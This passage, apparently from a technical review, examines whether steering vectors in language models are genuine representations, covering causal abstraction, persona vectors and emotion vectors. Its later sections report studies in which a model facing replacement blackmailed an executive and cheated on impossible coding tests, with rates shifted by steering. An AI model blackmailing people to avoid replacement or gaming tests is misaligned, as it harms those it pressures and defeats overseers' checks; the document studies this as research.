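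Yavuz looked for the same problem in pretrained language models with questions that require two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

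He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Often a few neurons were enough to change the answer, and in many cases two subsets with no neuron in common each changed it.

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions with two separate working subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

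Separate subsets of neurons that can each reverse a model's preference don't have to be separate mechanisms. Suppose each of 12 neurons reduces the model's preference for "Scar" by 1 logit and the effects add up. If the preference starts at 3.5 logits, any four neurons reverse it, so the 12 neurons can be split into three subsets that are each sufficient. If it starts at 7.5, reversing it takes eight neurons, so any two sufficient subsets must overlap. Both cases involve the same single mechanism, in which the preference reverses when the neurons' combined effect exceeds its starting value.

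Yavuz's results fit this account fairly well. The effects were roughly additive, although the effect of a subset was smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Separate working subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the initial preference was below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact counts aren't a strong test.

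It is also uncertain what the neurons represent. They had much weaker effects on other questions, so they weren't generic like the 12 neurons in the capital-city experiment. But replacing their activations with those from an unrelated two-step question also substantially reduced the preference for the correct answer, so part of the effect was disruption unrelated to Simba.

### When the map does the computing

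Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result about causal abstraction, which explains a network by matching its internal states to the steps of a simpler algorithm. The experimenter chooses an invertible map φ from activations to new numbers, some of which stand for a step of the algorithm. To test the match, she computes φ(h) for an activation h, replaces those numbers with the ones from another input, applies φ⁻¹ to get an activation and runs the rest of the network. The output should match the algorithm's output when the same step is replaced. Patching along a direction is the special case in which φ is a rotation.

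If φ can be any invertible map, however complicated, then any network that performs a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the steps of the algorithm;
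- the network gives the right answers.

Such a map can compute the algorithm itself. Different inputs give different activations, so φ can identify the input from its activation. Every possible output is produced by some activation, so φ⁻¹ can return one that produces the algorithm's answer. The test then succeeds even if the network never computes the algorithm's intermediate steps.

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that an experimenter could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In practice, though, training found maps that worked well. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a task that uses sentences in which two people appear and one gives something to the other. With a flexible nonlinear map, they perfectly matched an algorithm for the task to models with random weights, which can't do the task at all.

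Linear maps didn't have this problem. In the largest model, they came close to a perfect match only as the model learned the task during training. Ordinary steering and patching experiments are linear, so they can still be informative despite the theorem, but they depend on the assumption that the model encodes the concept linearly. If a concept lies on a curve, as weekdays seem to, testing for it may require a nonlinear map, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. A sensible control is to repeat the procedure on a model with random weights. If the procedure also succeeds on the random model, its success on the trained model shows little about what that model learned.

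### Claims about a class of vectors

Requiring a unique vector may be too strict. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. They suggest that explanations of neural networks might likewise only need to be useful for prediction and control. Similarly, a claim about representation can refer to a class of equivalent vectors, or to what those vectors have in common.

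For steering, the common part can be quite precise. In the three-coordinate example from earlier, several vectors had the same effect on the score, h₁ + h₂. Pushing each coordinate separately shows that the score responds equally to h₁ and h₂ and does not depend on h₃. The *reading weights* (1, 1, 0) are therefore identifiable even though the steering vector isn't. In general, if a score equals wᵀh plus a constant, the effects of d linearly independent pushes determine w exactly. Two steering vectors v have the same effect on that score when wᵀv is the same for both.

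If several components read the activation, their weights span a subspace, which can be identifiable even when no single direction within it is. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model find different individual features but similar subspaces. They also note that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same during training while the components that implement it change. They conclude that researchers should look for what stays constant and be willing to revise their choice of neurons, directions or circuits as the unit of explanation.

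An experimenter can compare subspaces even when the vectors that describe them look unrelated. Put k perpendicular vectors of length 1 from each subspace into the columns of U₁ and U₂, and calculate

overlap = (sum of the squared entries of U₁ᵀU₂) / k

The overlap between two subspaces is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the same plane as (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), so the overlap is 1 even though each vector in one pair is at least 45 degrees from both vectors in the other. Two random five-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional activation space have an expected overlap of about 0.001.

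The right unit may also vary between concepts. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that networks may contain several kinds of representation in several formats, and that we shouldn't expect one answer for all of them.

The comparison with physics has limits. Vectors that are equivalent under one measurement may differ under a finer one, as the refusal vectors of Joad and colleagues did once the comparison included the content of the replies. Some of the competing explanations in the XOR networks may not be equivalent either. If a network computes the intermediate steps of two algorithms in different neurons, each explanation may describe part of what the network does.

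A claim about a subspace can also be too easy to satisfy if the subspace is large, since all 4,096 dimensions together contain everything the model represents. A subspace therefore counts as a finding only if it is small. Replacing the components within it should change the behaviour much more than replacing those in random subspaces of equal size, and leaving out any one of its dimensions should weaken the effect.

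Reading weights show which directions later components would respond to, whether or not activations ever vary along them. In the invented politeness model, these directions include the dormant h₃. To exclude it, the experimenter has to combine the weights with the natural change from rude to polite text, which is (1, 1, 0, 0) when formality is fixed. Only the h₁ part of this change reaches the later components, so h₁ is the representation. In real models, the later components together may respond at least weakly to every direction, so the experimenter has to measure how much of the natural change in behaviour passes through a candidate subspace. The result will usually be a proportion instead of a yes or no.

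## Applying the tests to persona vectors

Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits such as malice or sycophancy. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced them in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Researchers use them to steer models, filter training data, and monitor how fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) changes a model's character. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes them as directions "that the model uses to express personas". This is the representation claim, which is stronger than steering or monitoring requires.

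### From a description of a trait to a vector

The experimenter starts with a description of the trait in ordinary language and turns it into contrast prompts. Chen and colleagues worked with chat models, so they could use the system prompt to instruct the model to show the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues wanted to know when persona vectors first appear in training, so they needed a method for base models, which haven't yet learned to follow instructions. They described a character called Alex, who is cruel in one version and kind in the other, and had the model continue a phrase such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside".

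Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers discarded continuations that scored too low on either scale. They averaged the activations over the tokens the model had written and took the difference of means v between the two versions. To steer, they used

h′ = h + cμv/‖v‖

where μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer. With c = 0.5, the push is half as long as a typical activation.

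As with the instructed refusals, the averages cover text the model has already written, so v may partly describe what cruel text is like. The score has a similar limitation because a judge who reads only the text can't easily tell a cruel tone from a cruel choice. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) therefore also records what the steered model decides, such as how much money it shares with another player.

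### What steering shows

The main experiments used OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout training. At the end of pretraining, steering raised the average score by 38 points for impoliteness, 16 for evil, 16 for sycophancy and 5 for humour. In a related test, the evil vector raised the score by 11 points on average, with a standard deviation of 26. This spread suggests that most continuations stayed harmless and a minority became very cruel.

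These results support the control claim, and comparisons with two kinds of baseline vector make it fairly secure. The researchers also steered with random vectors and with vectors computed after shuffling the labels of the contrast examples, both at the same length as the real ones. Neither kind changed the scores much, while the real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times as large.

Shuffling the labels is the more demanding control because the shuffled vector comes from the same activations, so it tends to lie in directions along which they vary. But it can't reveal a confound, because it breaks the link between the labels and everything that differs between the two sets of texts, including cruelty.

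Violent fiction is one possible confound. The description of the cruel Alex reads like a thriller, and so does some of the steered text. In one continuation about how Alex would advise someone to influence others, Alex says "Kill them", and a man just out of prison is then shot in the face. The judge gave this 91 for evil and 19 for coherence. An experimenter could compare violent stories about kind people with text showing non-violent malice to separate malice from violent fiction.

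The size of a steering effect is also a poor measure of how well a vector captures a trait. For sycophancy, the effect fell from 36 points to 16 between the last two copies of the model, although vectors from neighbouring copies pointed in similar directions. With only 20 test situations, some of the drop may be due to chance.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors from the first 0.22% of pretraining could already steer the finished chat model. They conclude that the model keeps these directions through later training instead of forming new ones. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, which is far above chance, but the refusal experiments showed that very different directions can produce the same behaviour. If an early vector worked only through the part it shares with the final one, it should have about 30% of the final vector's effect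 at the same length. Comparing the effects at several small strengths would test this.

### Three vectors for evil

The researchers also built one evil vector from short dialogues in which Alex takes part and another from stories that the model continues. The three vectors had pairwise cosine similarities below 0.5, but each could steer the model on the other kinds of text. The table shows the average increase in the evil score.

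| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

The differences between rows are small compared with the spread of the scores, and the dialogue vector's effect on stories was not statistically significant. The kind of text used for testing affected the scores more than the source of the vector did.

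Like the refusal vectors, the three may share one effective component. Suppose it made up 45% of each vector's squared length and the remaining parts were perpendicular to one another. An equal-weight average of the three, rescaled to the same length, would then have a shared component about 26% larger than each original vector's, so it should steer better. The researchers tested a combined vector, and its average effect was no larger than that of the best single one. But they made it by pooling the texts that passed the filter, and far more descriptions than dialogues passed, so it may mostly repeat the vector from descriptions.

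The three vectors also produced different kinds of evil. Cruelty for pleasure was rare with the dialogue vector, which more often led to harm justified by ideals. These results therefore don't justify calling any one of the vectors *the* evil direction. The results are compatible with a small subspace for evil, or with one shared direction plus parts specific to each kind of text.

### Predicting a trait before a reply and after fine-tuning

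Chen and colleagues also used the component along v just before a reply to predict how strongly the reply would express the trait. This supports the information claim, because it involves no steering. They measured the component before the model had written anything that could reveal the trait, but the prompt may still reveal it. If some prompts ask for cruelty and others for kindness, a direction that only encodes the instruction will predict the reply well. A stricter test would compare different replies to similar prompts.

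They further reported that changes in a trait after fine-tuning were strongly correlated with shifts along its vector. To measure such a shift, let h̄₀ and h̄₁ be the average activations before and after fine-tuning on the same prompts, and calculate

shift = vᵀ(h̄₁ − h̄₀)/‖v‖

A shift along v during fine-tuning is better evidence that v is a representation than steering success is. Steering can work through a dormant direction, but fine-tuning changes the weights to fit new data, without any reference to v. If fine-tuning still moves the activations along v whenever the trait gets stronger, then v tracks a change that the model can undergo without being steered, which a purely dormant direction would not do.

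A confound can still produce the correlation. Suppose the first number in an activation measures cruelty, the second measures harshness of tone, and the contrast examples gave v = (1, 3). The values in the last column are not divided by the length of v.

| Effect of fine-tuning | Change in cruelty | Change in harshness | Shift along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crueller and harsher | 1 | 1 | 4 |
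| Much crueller and harsher | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Harsher only | 0 | 2 | 6 |

In the first three rows, the shift predicts cruelty perfectly. The model in the last row is no crueller than before, but its shift is larger than the one in the second row. An experimenter would need to include fine-tuned models like this one to find out what v tracks.

The correlation also doesn't show that the model uses v. In the invented politeness model from the previous section, the direction (0, 1, 1, 0) combines an unused copy of politeness with a dormant direction. Fine-tuning for politeness would move activations along the copy, and steering would work through the dormant part, so this direction would pass both tests. Subtracting exactly the measured shift from the fine-tuned model's activations would reveal the problem, because the subtraction would undo only half of the change in the politeness score.

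### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic researchers have tested similar vectors in a much wider range of situations. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues.

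There is strong evidence that the vectors carry information. In one test, a user reports taking a painkiller, and only the dose changes between prompts. The "terrified" vector was more active in later layers when the dose was dangerous. In another test, the emotion vectors' activations just before a reply predicted their activations during the reply (correlation 0.87) better than their activations at the end of the user's message did (0.59), so the vectors did not simply reflect the user's mood. That comparison used only eight prompts.

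The researchers also rejected a vector that failed on ordinary text. They had trained a probe to detect a character's lasting emotional state, including emotions the character wasn't expressing. It identified the correct emotion out of 15 in 39–83% of held-out dialogues, depending on the scenario, where chance was about 7%. But the passages that activated it most in a large collection of ordinary documents had little discernible emotional content, so the researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

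Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and calculated an Elo rating for each activity from its choices. They measured how well each emotion vector's activation predicted the ratings, then steered with 35 of the vectors. Vectors that predicted higher ratings tended to raise them, and those that predicted lower ratings tended to lower them (r = 0.85). This is stronger evidence than one vector working, because there is no reason to expect the effects of dormant directions to match the natural correlations. It is weaker evidence for 35 separate representations. The pleasantness of the emotions explained much of the pattern, so most of the vectors may affect preferences through a shared pleasantness component.

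The natural variation and the steering push don't match well in size, either. The "blissful" vector's activation ranged from −0.019 to 0.038 across the activities. If these are cosine similarities, as in some of the paper's other measurements, the natural range is about 6% of the activation's length. The steering push, applied at several layers, was 50% of that length, or about nine times as large. It raised the ratings by 212 points on average, while the unsteered ratings span 2,364 points. Natural variation along this vector therefore seems to account for little of the model's preferences. The comparison is rough because strong steering also made the model lose track of what the activity was.

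Steering strongly affected preferences only in the middle layers, although the correlations were similar at every layer. This suggests that the component that affects the choice reads the emotion in the middle layers. Sofroniew and colleagues propose that attention heads do this. Blocking those heads and steering again would test this directly.

### Desperation, blackmail and random vectors

The best-known result from the emotion study concerns a fictional company in which an AI assistant learns that it will soon be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. A push equal to 5% of the activation's typical length had these effects:

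| Vector | Blackmail rate when added | Blackmail rate when subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 72% | 0% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% |

These pushes were a tenth as long as those in the preference experiment, so they were less likely to produce unnatural activations. There was also evidence without steering, since the "desperate" vector was more active on the prompts that led to more blackmail across six versions of the scenario.

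The main experiments didn't include random vectors, and another experiment shows why they matter. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a LessWrong post, reports that steering seemed at first to suppress blackmail, but a random vector of the same length then suppressed it just as much by generally disrupting the model. Blackmail takes several steps of planning, so almost any disturbance might prevent it.

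This makes the two rates of 0% hard to interpret. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector also reduced blackmail, as we'd expect if disruption were part of the cause. The increases to 72% and 66% are much better evidence, because general disruption is unlikely to make a model plan blackmail more often. The other emotion vectors are also a partial control, since they were built in the same way but had different effects.

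Steering had a similar effect on reward hacking, in which a model passes a test by cheating. On programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, the model cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" vector subtracted and about 70% of the time with it added. In one example from Sofroniew and colleagues, the steered model cheated without showing any emotion, so the vector didn't work only by making emotional words more likely.

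But the stories may mix desperation with rule-breaking. The published examples for "desperate" include a researcher who sends copies of his work to his personal email when his employer takes him off a project, and a man who approaches a woman even though he will be arrested if he contacts her again. If many of the stories are like this, the vector also contains a willingness to break rules, which could cause blackmail by itself. An experimenter could check by computing a new vector from stories about desperate people who follow the rules.

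The study also compared the model before and after post-training. Post-training made "gloomy" and "brooding" more active and "playful" less active, and the example replies became more sombre. However, the shifts on neutral prompts were very similar to those on emotionally charged ones (r = 0.90), so post-training seems to have moved the activations in much the same way regardless of the prompt. A generally more restrained writing style could have caused this shift, which could therefore mislead someone monitoring fine-tuning.

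### A direction for asking clarifying questions

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) is a smaller study that tested a single direction more completely. It gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 100 requests with a mildly unkind or inappropriate premise, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. The model asked a clarifying question in 42 cases and answered in most of the others.

A probe on the activation just before the reply predicted which it would do with up to 87% balanced accuracy. To find out how much of this came from the prompts, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that had written none of the replies. That probe reached 72%. The larger model's activations therefore seem to contain more than the obvious ambiguity of a request, although the larger model may just understand the request better.

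He then used half of the requests to compute a difference of means at layer 40 of 80, and steered the model on the other half. A typical activation at this layer has a length of 12.1.

| Steering strength α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of clarifying questions | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The effect grew with steering strength in both directions, and the text stayed fluent. The largest vectors added or subtracted were about as long as the activation, but subtracting one a quarter of that length still had a clear effect. The experiment did not include a random vector for comparison. A disrupted model might stop asking questions, but it is hard to see why it would ask relevant ones more often.

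Directional ablation reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50. When Jalal-Kamali swapped the two halves and computed a new direction, the number fell from 23 to 5. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, and each separated the two kinds of request in the half it hadn't been computed from. The same vector passed the tests for information, addition and removal. A regularised classifier separated the requests about equally well, but its directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of only 0.29, probably because a classifier's weights also depend on the noise.

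Ablating a random direction barely changed the number of questions, but this is a weak control. In 8,192 dimensions, an activation of length 12.1 typically has a component of only about 0.13 along a random direction, so the ablation removes almost nothing. A fairer comparison would ablate a direction computed from shuffled labels, or one along which the activation has as large a component as it does along the tested direction.

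It is also unclear what the direction represents. The two averages come from different requests, and the requests that led to questions were more ambiguous. The direction might represent how ambiguous a request is, with the model asking a question when the ambiguity is high, or it might represent the decision to ask. Either would be a real representation and would fit all of these results. To help separate the two, researchers could sample many replies to the same request, which keeps its ambiguity constant, and compare later activations between the replies that ask and those that answer.

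### Tests passed and missing

The table covers the main experiments in each study.

| Test | Persona vectors (Moskvoretskii and colleagues) | Emotion vectors (Sofroniew and colleagues) | Clarifying questions (Jalal-Kamali) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect follows steering strength | One strength per trait in the main test | Mostly, but "angry" peaks and then declines | Yes |
| Random vectors when steering | Yes, with little effect | None, but other emotions give a partial control | None |
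| Directional ablation | None | None, only subtraction | Yes, with a weak random control |
| Prediction without steering | Not tested, but Chen and colleagues report it | Yes | Yes, better than from a small model |
| Vectors from other examples | Cosines below 0.5, but all steer | Dialogues give similar vectors | Cosine of 0.82 between halves |
| Conflict cases | None | Some, such as the changed dose | None |
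| Later components that use the direction | Not traced | Narrowed to the middle layers | Not traced |
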